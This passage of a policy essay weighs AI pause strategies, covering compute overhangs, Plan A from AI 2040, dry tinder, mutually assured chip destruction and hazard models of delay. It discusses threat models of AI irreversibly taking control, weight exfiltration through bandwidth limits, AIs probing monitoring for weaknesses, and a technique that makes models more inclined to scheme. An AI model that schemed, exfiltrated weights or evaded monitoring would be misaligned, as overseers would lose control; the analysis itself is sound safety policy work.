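Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, made the argument more carefully in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023). The essay defends his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Critics said this work had hastened dangerous AI by making AI more useful. Christiano replied that without it, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt later.

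In a later exchange with critics, he found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring the end point forward by only half a year. Progress also depends on chips, investment, training new researchers and building products. Impressive AI speeds these up, but by less than a year, because they take time too.

On these numbers, a year of acceleration removes one year now and gives back half a year later. That breaks even if a year near the end is worth twice as much for safety as a year now. The same reasoning can be turned around to value a one-year pause:

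net gain = 1 − (share lost to catch-up × value of a later year)

If catch-up takes back half of a one-year pause, the pause gains half a year of safety work when later years are worth the same as current ones. It gains nothing when later years are worth twice as much, and loses the equivalent of one current year when they are worth four times as much.

Christiano thinks that years near the end are much more valuable, because researchers will have better systems to study and more people will take the danger seriously. He still didn't favour acceleration in 2023. He thought it had probably been good until around GPT-3, released in 2020, and had since become harmful on balance, though less harmful than it would be without the overhang effect. He also thought he was fairly likely to change his mind about the date.

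How much more a later year of alignment research is worth than a current one depends on when the comparison is made. In 2015 there was little to study, so a year near the end might have been worth many times more. If Amodei is right that the most productive period for alignment work has already begun, the ratio in 2026 is much closer to one, and a pause is worthwhile even if catch-up cancels most of the delay. That makes Christiano's argument weaker today than when he wrote it, though not because of a flaw in its logic.

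### When early spending helps

Early spending gives people extra time with strong models only if dangerous AI arrives after spending has stopped rising quickly. Suppose spending on the largest training runs will reach its ceiling in 2030 whatever happens. If dangerous AI comes in 2035, spending more in 2026 gives researchers better models to study for a few years and makes little difference by 2035. But if dangerous AI would otherwise come in 2028, while spending is still climbing, spending more in 2026 makes it arrive sooner and leaves less time to prepare.

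Recent forecasts fit the second case better. Vladimir_Nesov expects funding to support the present growth in training compute until about 2029, and Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder is mid-2028. If both are roughly right, the most dangerous systems will arrive before spending levels off, and the main condition for Altman's argument does not hold.

A reply to *Are short timelines actually bad?* points out that the argument supports faster progress only when it comes from greater spending, and is compatible with slowing AI in other ways, such as persuading companies to publish less. Another reply adds that slowing progress just before AI becomes dangerous is worth much more than slowing it earlier.

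Critics have also used Altman's own conduct against the argument. In *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that someone worried about a compute overhang should not try to expand the world's supply of chips. Lovely later commented that the essay had aged well, since OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same criticism on their book's website, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, and call Altman's argument an excuse.

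The chip drive weakens Altman's argument mainly by showing that a premise was wrong, since an argument can be right even if the person who made it doesn't act on it. Altman assumes that the supply of computing power grows on its own, so that an early AGI arrives before the chips do. In practice, progress in AI increased the supply of chips. The computing power of AI chips sold grew about sixfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Most AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI, and a training cluster becomes available for other work as soon as the training run ends, so there can still be an overhang even if chips in constant use by the strongest AI don't count as one.

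### A model in which a pause backfires

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* tries to calculate how overhangs affect the speed of takeoff. It adds up three inputs on a logarithmic scale:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Takeoff starts when the total of the three inputs reaches a fixed threshold. Each input has limited room for improvement, and once takeoff starts, AI quickly uses up whatever room is left. Because the threshold is fixed, developers can't use up the room in all three beforehand. If they reach the threshold mainly by spending more, they leave more software improvements undiscovered. Software matters most in the model because it has the most room left and AI can improve it fastest, without waiting for new factories or data centres.

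The model also accounts for how the training cluster is used after training. Under its scaling assumptions, 100 times the investment produces an AI ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, and the bigger cluster can then run ten times as many copies of it. Because extra researchers bring diminishing returns, those copies improve software about three times as fast.

The essay tests what happens if developers use up the room for investment three times as fast before takeoff. Without the effect of extra copies, the maximum speed of takeoff rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. With that effect, it rises from 24 to 52. The author set some parameters arbitrarily, describes the numbers as illustrative, and warns that the essay, which took 33 hours, may be wrong in important ways.

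Despite the title, the test simulates extra spending, not a pause. It is relevant to pauses because a pause on software research would also leave more software improvements for AI to find during takeoff. This is a reasonable warning about pausing research while chips keep improving. But it also counts against Altman's argument, because in this model a surge of early spending makes takeoff more than twice as fast if dangerous AI is near.

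The essay's logic suggests that takeoff would be slower after a halt on chips with research continuing, though the essay doesn't simulate this case. By the time developers reached the threshold, they would already have found more of the software improvements, and they would have fewer chips on which to run AI researchers. The model therefore gives some support to a hardware halt, even though it was built to show how pauses can backfire.

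One commenter objected that the model undervalues early spending because the room for investment doubles every couple of years as chip production expands. Another pointed out that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody is in control. Governments that could coordinate might choose to go far more slowly than those limits allow, and a pause might help them learn to coordinate.

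### Overhang in other technologies

If overhangs were common, they should have appeared in other technologies. Jeffrey Heninger looked for them in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, and his short answer is no. He examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from 21 case studies and a database of 135 technologies. He looked for steady growth, then a pause caused by something external, such as a war or a law, then rapid growth back to the old trend because inputs had improved.

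The land speed record came closest. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. One new record followed in 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, and private buyers could get them once the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. Jet-powered cars raised the record very quickly for two years, almost to the old trend, before progress stalled again. Heninger notes that few people spent much money on the record, and somebody might have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more.

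The graph for optical fibre looks even more like an overhang, with a pause followed by a full return to trend. But the cause was technical, because the fourth generation of fibre needed three big changes at once, while earlier generations had usually needed one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast growth as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them. Neither case shows what happens after a government lifts a ban.

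Prohibition in the United States ended completely in 1933, after 13 years in which industry in general had become much more efficient. Heninger couldn't find good data on the cost of making alcohol, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that the price fell suddenly.

Nuclear power is a comparable case. Reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules raised their cost. Supporters of nuclear power say that looser rules might cut costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. Nobody expects reactors to become a million times cheaper, which is what would happen if costs fell to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now.

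Heninger suggests three reasons why overhangs are rare. Temporary bans tend to become permanent, or to end with stricter rules. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. Bans also destroy hype, so investors leave quickly, while talented people leave more slowly but take longer to come back. Finally, a ban reduces demand for the technology's inputs, so the inputs improve more slowly.

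He concludes that AI would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than leap ahead. This is useful evidence against treating a leap as the default, but it doesn't rule one out. Very few technologies have had a long pause imposed from outside while a crucial input improved 16-fold, so there have been few chances to see an overhang. Bans also tend to persist, which is a reason to think a pause won't end but little evidence about what happens if it does.

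How much a pause reduces demand for AI chips depends on what it bans. A ban on both training and using AI would remove most of the market for them. A ban on training alone would leave all the customers for inference, and chips bought to serve them can often train models as well. Demand for inference would then fund better chips during the pause, just as demand for military aircraft funded better engines while nobody was trying to break the land speed record. Heninger's study therefore offers less reassurance about a training ban with unrestricted chip production than about any other policy considered here.

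### Objections to closing an overhang early

Even if overhangs are real, developers shouldn't necessarily use them up as fast as they can. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that closing a capability overhang and discovering a new capability are the same activity. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. Players of the text game AI Dungeon knew about this trick for several years before it became widely known, after which companies started training models to reason this way. Conjecture believes this delay slowed progress drastically, and that publishing the trick earlier to avoid surprises would only have brought dangerous AI closer. Critics replied that the trick spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, so earlier publicity would have changed little.

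Conjecture also argued that small advances now have large effects later because progress compounds. A reply in the discussion of *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* showed that this isn't true of plain exponential growth. If capability C grows according to

dC/dt = kC

then multiplying it by m brings every later milestone forward by (ln m) ÷ k, whenever the boost happens. At 12-fold growth a year, a sudden doubling saves about three months, whether it comes now or in five years.

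Conjecture's point could still hold if growth is faster than exponential, for example because AI increasingly speeds up its own development. If capability C grows as dC/dt = kC², the time left before it shoots upwards is 1 ÷ (kC), and doubling C halves that time. A doubling ten years before that point brings it five years closer, but a doubling two years before brings it only one year closer. Early advances would therefore do much more harm than they appear to, and early delays would be more valuable.

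The same discussion listed three conditions under which closing an overhang is clearly good: someone would close it soon anyway, closing it early doesn't attract more investment or lead to further discoveries, and the overhang isn't the last thing keeping developers from building dangerous AI. The second condition did not hold for ChatGPT, which attracted a great deal of investment.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that using all the available hardware would make progress gradual. On their book's website, they argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence was gradual from one generation to the next, but far too quick for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand better versions run on the same hardware. Large efficiency gains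 seem possible, since a data centre uses as much power as a small city and a person about as much as a large light bulb.

Chips also become available when training ends. A reader of Stein-Perlman's essay estimated that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run, so the training cluster could have run more than 1,000 copies. Tripling a model's size multiplies the compute needed to train it by nine and the compute needed to run it by three, so this gap widens as models grow. The first AGI could therefore arrive with a large overhang even if nobody paused. This is a strong objection to racing and supports limiting the number of chips, but a badly designed pause could still do harm by adding to the overhang.

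### Direct and indirect effects

Defenders of a pause also complain that critics give an indirect effect more weight than the direct one. A pause directly delays dangerous AI. Faster progress afterwards is a side effect, and it would have to outweigh the delay to make the pause harmful overall. That can happen, but critics need to argue it for a particular policy and give numbers, and they often do neither.

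Even if AI progress catches up completely after a pause, dangerous AI cannot arrive before the pause ends. A three-year pause therefore delays it by at least two years if it would otherwise have arrived in one, but if it would have arrived in ten, the same pause followed by complete catch-up doesn't delay it at all. People who expect AI to take a long time therefore have the most reason to worry about an overhang, and they also have the least reason to pause now.

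How much people lose to catch-up also depends on how long it takes. If the last stage before superintelligence would normally last two years, and developers need two years to use up the backlog, researchers have as much time with near-dangerous systems as they would have had without a pause. They have less time if developers use up the backlog within a few months. This could happen after a training ban that didn't restrict inference, because the chips would already be installed, but it seems unlikely after a chip halt. Fast catch-up isn't always worse, since it can reduce the time people spend exposed to dangerous but not yet decisive AI.

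### Lifting the limit gradually

Stein-Perlman advises anyone who designs a limit to plan how it will end. It could expire on a fixed date, or end when developers meet some condition. A government could repeal it after a rival country's breakthrough, or a court could strike it down. He would prefer the limit to rise gradually or be replaced by safety tests for each large training run.

A pause is hard to end gradually if chips are uncontrolled. In the first row of the table, the backlog is 432-fold. Chips and methods together keep growing about 7.6-fold a year, so if governments raise the permitted level 12-fold a year, the backlog takes about 13 years to clear. To clear it in three years, they would have to raise the limit about 57-fold a year, which is the rapid progress they wanted to avoid. The alternative is to keep the limit in force indefinitely, but then the jump available to anyone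 who breaks it keeps growing.

If chip production is still halted, the backlog is 27-fold and grows only threefold a year. Governments could raise the limit 12-fold a year, no faster than AI was improving before the pause, and clear the backlog in about two years and five months. They could then let chip production restart.

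## Growing chips or growing algorithms during a slowdown

Governments that want to slow AI progress without stopping it have to choose whether to allow more chips or better algorithms. If they let effective compute double every year, it would rise about 1,000-fold in ten years. That growth could come from running today's algorithms on 1,000 times as many chips, or from running algorithms 1,000 times as efficient on today's chips. The best permitted AI might be about equally capable either way. But if the agreement then collapsed, the first approach would leave a huge amount of hardware ready for a race to superintelligence, while the second would leave algorithms that make even a small hidden cluster dangerous.

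### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for growing chips is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). The project stresses that this year-by-year story is a recommendation to governments, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but a deal between the United States and China delays it until 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expects superintelligence sooner than 2030, in which case a real deal would have to start earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the alternatives that the project also sketches: sabotaging rival projects to gain time, using the American lead to work on safety, racing ahead, and shutting everything down.

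The deal begins with a ban of about six months on large-scale AI research in 2029. Afterwards both governments send auditors into the chip factories and data centres, and new chips go only to licensed sites. Companies keep training and selling models, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, they raise the limit quickly in the early 2030s and stop in the middle of the decade, at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these expert-level AIs then work on alignment. If they don't solve it, the pause can go on indefinitely, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo.

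Plan A slows AI down while speeding up the production of AI chips. It restrains software directly. Companies may look for better algorithms, but they have to publish what they find, and a consortium of governments decides which methods are too dangerous to use. Most of the improvement is supposed to come from larger training runs, so total compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, twice the present growth rate of AI chip sales, and then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year until 2040.

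*AI 2040 transparency plan* would make research public by having companies do it in data centres separate from the ones that serve customers. Anyone could ask to see the code or the models' written reasoning, and could rent chips there to run experiments. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would stay secret. Each site could send out only about one megabyte per second, and everything it sent would become public, to make the weights hard to steal.

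According to Astral Codex Ten, copying a model out over a connection limited to one megabyte per second would take decades, but this is true only of gigantic models. That speed allows about 32 terabytes a year, so a ten-terabyte model would take about four months. The public record of everything that leaves the site may protect the weights better than the speed limit does.

### Reasons to let chips grow

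Algorithms are harder to contain than data centres because a researcher can memorise an algorithm and leave with it. The transparency plan roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to hidden projects under full publication, 47% if researchers worked inside a guarded site and the public saw only edited reports, and 14% even if researchers and auditors stayed inside and sent no information out. The plan cautions that these estimates don't come from security experts. It concludes that the best protection is to have few new algorithms to leak and to get progress from chips, which inspectors can count.

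Extra chips also let developers choose safer methods that need more compute, a requirement known as a safety tax. The main example is having models reason in readable words instead of "neuralese", the model's internal numbers. Suppose a readable model needs ten times as much compute to match an unreadable one. If compute grows fivefold a year, chipmakers can supply the difference in about 17 months. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would have to accept a weaker model or run far fewer copies.

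*AI 2040* expresses the hope that publication will also make unreadable methods less tempting, since a company that invented a better one would have to share it with its competitors. That incentive may be weak. According to a comment in the discussion of *AI 2040*, Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, has since accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress will have to come from regulation.

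Safety research by AI also needs chips. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years, but finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. This is probably the best reason to grow chips, because a hardware halt would give up most of that labour. But the labour helps only if people can tell good alignment research from bad. Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects people and AIs working together in this way to settle on wrong answers. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI down. By then, however, those leaders would have many more chips to secure.

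Officials also probably could not hold algorithms back while the number of chips grew. One critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper about a training dataset meant to make its AI smoother to use. The model also seems a little smarter, though benchmarks don't show it, and the paper is too vague for outsiders to work out fully what the company did. Before American and Indian regulators make any progress, European and American companies have probably copied something like the technique. A month later, a report suggests that the technique may make models more inclined to scheme against people, and a busy president has to persuade other leaders to withdraw it. The critic doubts that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than half, and trusts governments much more to control factories and chips.

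Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, adds to this doubt. If the model is right, fivefold growth in chips would make better algorithms easier to find while officials were trying to limit them.

### Dry tinder

If the deal broke down, developers could use all the chips built while it lasted. The plan's authors and critics call this stock dry tinder, because a fire would spread through it quickly. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought works out how much faster takeoff would become. Compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes takeoff about five times as fast, so

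takeoff speed-up = 5<sup>n</sup>

where n is the number of tenfold increases. If the deal breaks in 2033, takeoff is 25 times as fast (5<sup>2</sup>). If it breaks in 2040, takeoff is about 600 times as fast (5<sup>4</sup> = 625). The table applies the same rule to a takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030, and adds two slower paths for chips.

| Growth in compute from 2030 | Compute in 2033 | Takeoff after a breakdown in 2033 | Compute in 2040 | Takeoff after a breakdown in 2040 |
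|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100× | 2 weeks | 10,000× | 14 hours |
| 1.58-fold a year | 4× | 5 months | 100× | 2 weeks |
| No new chips | 1× | 1 year | 1× | 1 year |

The middle row shows the milder policy of slowing chip production, which would leave about as much dry tinder in 2040 as Plan A leaves in 2033. Plan A allows roughly the same growth in chip production after 2034, so most of its extra danger comes from the first four years.

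The 600-fold figure is probably too high. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that more chips can't speed up some work, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. If 5% of a year's research had to happen at its normal speed, takeoff would last at least 18 days. The multiplier of five is also uncertain. With 2.5, the figure that one of the forecasting model's developers used for experiments alone, takeoff in 2040 would be 39 times as fast and last about nine days. With either correction, takeoff would last days or weeks rather than hours, which would still leave governments very little time to react.

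Kokotajlo described the problem more mildly to 80,000 Hours, saying that a race after a breakdown might start with ten or even 100 times as much compute. That range fits a breakdown in the first few years, but at the plan's growth rates, compute would increase about 10,000-fold by 2040.

Unused algorithms add to the danger. Since companies publish methods that the consortium then bans, a country that broke the deal could start using all of them almost immediately. The number of companies and countries with enough chips for a very fast takeoff would also grow through the 2030s. Each would have a reason to cheat first, for fear that another was about to.

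How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. As Forethought notes, if takeoff were already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a rapid takeoff altogether, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A could create a new danger. Another commenter on the essay makes a related argument for limiting chips. The commenter doubts that today's language models will set off a takeoff by themselves, but worries that they bring in the money for hardware that some later discovery could use.

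### Making the chips easy to destroy

The plan addresses dry tinder through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival country. If either country broke the deal, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the data centres. The plan uses third countries in the hope that this could happen without bloodshed or a world war. Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips out of the other's reach, in roughly the proportions that existed before the deal.

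Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada, especially if the reason is that the country is an easy target. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is one of the harder parts, provided the economics work out.

Davidson doubts that anyone would detect cheating in time. Three days of uncertainty would take up about a fifth of a two-week takeoff and would outlast a 14-hour one. The country that cheated could also copy its models and algorithms to a safe place before its data centres were destroyed, then start the next race with a lead. It might have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to help find these weaknesses, although the people who strengthen the monitoring need to study them too.

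Destroying the data centres could also take too long. The cheating country could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism or fly in troops to defend the sites. Keeping its armed forces out of the host country and the surrounding area would help. Enforcement gets harder when a third power catches up. If some of Europe's data centres were near China, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them, and China and Europe could cheat together.

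Davidson's greatest worry is that nobody would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation, but here the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheater. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. It would also fall further behind. In the plan's version of 2040, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%, but if only the reserves survived, China would have a tenth as much as the United States.

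Destroying data centres would not be enough either, because factories and robots could quickly replace them. China would have to destroy the factories and robots too, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and everyone receives a dividend funded by the AI economy. The more successful the plan is, the harder it is to believe that a president would order the destruction of that economy within a few days.

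Davidson suggests one way round this, which is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck the world economy. It would also give AI enormous destructive power, possibly before anyone had solved alignment, to enforce a plan meant to keep AI under control.

One reader of Forethought's essay replied that good enough monitoring of chips would solve most of these problems. Monitoring would help with detection, but it could not make a government willing to sacrifice its own economy. In the discussion of its scenario, the AI Futures Project replied that growing compute is better than growing algorithms specifically in a reversible deal with assured destruction of chips. If the threat to destroy chips isn't credible, the project's case for growing them is much weaker.

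### Growing algorithms instead

Forethought's alternative is to ban new AI chips and fabs, and let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. This resembles a hardware halt, except that governments would also control how quickly developers adopted new methods. If the deal broke down, everyone would start racing with the chips they had when it began. The last row of the table is a little optimistic for this case, because better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers.

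Leaks are more dangerous under this plan because there is more to leak. If algorithms become 1,000 times as efficient over ten years, as in the example, and the leak estimates apply on a logarithmic scale, a 67% leak would make hidden chips about 100 times as useful for training. A 14% leak would make them only 2.6 times as useful.

Growing algorithms therefore requires much more secrecy than Plan A does. To get leaks down to 14%, governments would have to keep researchers inside sealed sites and largely give up the public scrutiny that Plan A values most. Davidson proposes partial remedies, such as favouring algorithms that work only at large scale and designing software that runs badly on unauthorised chips. Findings by Gundlach and colleagues offer some hope that future algorithms will depend on scale.

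A fixed stock of chips would also push developers towards neuralese sooner. Davidson replies that people will have to learn to align unreadable systems eventually, and could develop them with help from weaker, readable ones. Plan A would provide much more capable readable AIs for the same job. This is a real advantage, which Davidson calls "a big deal", but running those AIs requires a larger stock of chips, which could also fuel a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

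Progress in algorithms is harder to predict than progress in chips. Another point in the replies to Forethought is that somebody might discover a method that learns from far fewer examples, which would cause a jump in capability. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns and make progress much faster. A ban on chips might therefore fail to keep software growth slow.

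Some people who worked on Plan A also take limits on chips seriously. One contributor to *AI 2040* favours a version that lets algorithms improve but slows their progress by heavily restricting the supply of chips, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That looks optimistic now that AI does a growing share of the research, since the 1,000-fold worked example took 17 years only by assuming that research slowed sharply. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up from the AI Futures Project, acknowledges Davidson's criticism and says that a version that mainly limits compute might be easier to enforce.

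Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but argues for starting with algorithms because it keeps more options open. If governments later find that they can't align unreadable systems, they can still build more chips, and by then they will know more about hidden projects and whether the threat of destruction works. Governments that start with chips will have to give up expensive data centres and factories if they later find that they can't reliably monitor or destroy the chips.

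This is a good argument against building chips quickly, but it leaves out the fact that governments can destroy chips, however reluctantly, while they can't make researchers forget a published idea. Switching to chip growth later would also be slow, because a new advanced factory takes four or five years to build. The argument therefore seems to favour growing both inputs slowly at first more than letting algorithms advance faster than chips.

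### One author's estimates

One of Plan A's authors has estimated the chance of a great future under three policies:

- 95% with a well-run ten-year version of Plan A that follows the path in the scenario
- 50% with a ten-year uniform slowdown that relies on harsh compute caps and makes no exceptions for safety research
- 20% with no slowdown

These estimates are personal judgements, not measurements. They imply that slowing down at all is worth 30 percentage points and doing it well another 45. They rest on the view that time helps only if researchers spend it on the right systems, with plenty of help from AI and enough spare compute for safer methods.

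The 95% figure for Plan A assumes that governments carry it out well, so it leaves out much of what worries Forethought. If a breakdown left no chance of a great future, a 47% chance of breakdown would lower the figure to about 50%. Compute caps could also break down, but they would leave fewer chips behind. The 50% figure also doesn't estimate the success of Forethought's plan, which would control the growth of algorithms and could allow for safety research. The numbers don't translate directly into extinction risk either, because humanity could survive without having a great future, for example under a permanent dictatorship.

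Kokotajlo is less optimistic than the 95% figure suggests. He told 80,000 Hours that Plan A would still carry roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The authors give only a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt anything like it. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

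## When delay lowers the total risk

Kokotajlo's comparison with Russian roulette also shows how a delay could fail. Someone who waits ten years before pulling the trigger is in as much danger as someone who pulls it today, unless somebody takes out a bullet in the meantime. Similarly, a hardware halt lowers the total risk of extinction only if something makes AI less dangerous before the halt ends, or if the halt never ends.

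### Adding up the hazard

If the hazard is 1% a month, a year adds up to a total hazard of 0.12. The chance of catastrophe is slightly lower, about 11%, because a catastrophe can happen only once. The general formula is

P = 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>

where P is the probability of catastrophe and H is the total hazard. State risk adds to H for every month people spend with a given level of AI, and step risk adds to it for every gain in capability. Safety knowledge scales both down:

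H = (state hazard × months + step hazard × capability gained) × e<sup>−S</sup>

Here S measures safety knowledge by the protection it gives, so adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. All these quantities change as AI improves, so a full calculation adds up the hazard month by month.

Suppose that building superintelligence at full speed has a total hazard of 1.386, which is a 75% chance of catastrophe. Governments pause for 12 months first, and the AI already in use carries a hazard of 0.5% a month, so the pause adds 0.06. If nobody learns anything useful during the pause, the total hazard becomes 1.446 and the risk rises to about 76%. If people learn enough to halve the hazard after the pause, the total becomes 0.753 (0.06 + 0.693) and the risk falls to about 53%.

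This pause breaks even if it removes 4.3% of the later hazard (0.06 ÷ 1.386). If the risk at full speed were 10% instead of 75%, the same pause would have to remove 57% of the later hazard, so halving it would not be enough. Delay is therefore easier to justify for people who think AI is very dangerous. The difference is smaller than these figures suggest, though, because someone who puts the overall risk at 10% would probably also expect less danger during the pause.

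### When slowing down only moves the date

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies how the speed of technological progress affects humanity's chance of surviving in the long run. If every dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments later doesn't change the total risk. A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* illustrates this with Bostrom's comparison of inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, where drawing more slowly doesn't change the chance that one of the balls is black.

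Slow progress increases state risk because people spend longer at each dangerous level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that speeding up all technology together usually lowers the total risk, as long as the world eventually becomes safe. They add that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety.

However, this result requires everything that affects safety to speed up equally. The paper gives an example in which this doesn't happen and slower progress is safer. Technology gets more dangerous as it advances, while safety tools and policies improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology grows with time t as (1 + t)<sup>k</sup> and the safety tools divide the hazard by (1 + t)<sup>2</sup>, the total hazard is 1 ÷ (1 − k) for any k below 1. With k at 0.5, the total is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving. That chance is 37% if technology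 stops advancing (k = 0), and catastrophe is certain if k is 1 or more.

A hardware halt is closer to this example than to a general slowdown, since it would hold back AI while lawmakers, inspectors and many safety researchers kept working. The match is imperfect because some safety research needs chips too.

### What the extra time can change

A delay can remove risk in three main ways: people gain safety knowledge, build better institutions, or never take the dangerous step.

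Better institutions lower the hazard by changing how people use AI and how they respond when something goes wrong. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives some examples. A company could put one person in charge of responding to signs of misalignment, with the authority to withdraw a model, and could plan in advance for a training run that turns out more capable than expected. Companies could also use the time to improve their security, so that nobody steals a dangerous model. Institutional gains can be fragile, because a new government can dismiss the inspectors the last one hired.

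A permanent halt would avoid all the step risk from levels of AI that nobody reaches. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, doubts this option will be available, because governments change, many countries could eventually build AI, and algorithms are hard to control. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with 1% of the leader's compute would catch up with the halted frontier in about four and a half years. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year, it would take two years. Both figures assume research continues at full speed during the halt.

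A permanent halt also carries risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if the world stays at a level of technology with any constant annual risk of catastrophe, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Even 0.1% a year adds up to a 63% risk over a thousand years. In the 2025 version of their paper, they find that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero. This is an argument against stopping technology forever, but a weak one against stopping AI for ten years, because 0.1% a year would add only about 1% over that time.

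Carlsmith uses the same 0.1% a year for existential risks other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would remove those risks completely, another year of delay is worthwhile on this accounting whenever it lowers AI risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks this should be quite easy to achieve for years, but that it may not stay easy for decades because researchers will make the easiest improvements first.

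This threshold allows much longer waits than Bostrom's timing model, which counts the deaths of people now alive. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Replacing Bostrom's 2.5% yearly death rate with 0.1% lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 29 years. If the risk halves each year, the best wait goes from 2.6 years to 7. Even so, at some point another year of waiting adds more risk than it removes, and Carlsmith thinks some advocates of a halt demand too much before ending it, such as a formal proof of safety.

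### Gan's model of a year's delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the hazard formula to an AI company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers a takeoff that begins with the automated coder and ends with AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Regulators promise a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline under which no level of capability arrives more than a year late. Without the deadline, a rival could take the lead.

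The main numbers come from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. If independent assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%. The United States would have roughly a year to spare, because China would need that long to catch up if American progress stopped. The project says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

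Gan adds his own assumptions that compute doubles every six months and that, at full speed, half of it goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. He also assumes that state risk and step risk contribute equally to the hazard, which grows so quickly that three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

The most important number is the productivity of safety research, which Gan defines as the share of all later hazard that a month of research removes. Nobody has measured it, so Gan calculates how high it would have to be for a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff to lower the risk from 75% to 40%. When safety gets its usual 5% of compute, research would have to remove 8.3% of the hazard each month, which would halve it about every eight months.

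This is probably the weakest part of the calibration. The AI Futures Project's 40% is for a system of risk limits, rather than a pause at the start. That system would also reward companies for choosing safer designs and closely monitoring their models. Gan credits the whole improvement to research done during the pause, so 8.3% could be too high.

In Gan's main policy, the company first spends 12 months using all its compute for safety research and makes no progress in capability. Then it follows the original 18-month path, a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled by then, it needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to keep the original pace, and the other seven-eighths goes to safety.

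The policy keeps both of the regulators' promises only if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the fitted value, which means that an ordinary month of research removes about 5.8% of the later hazard. At exactly that level, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, against 75% at full speed. If research is as productive as the fitted value, the risk falls to 2%.

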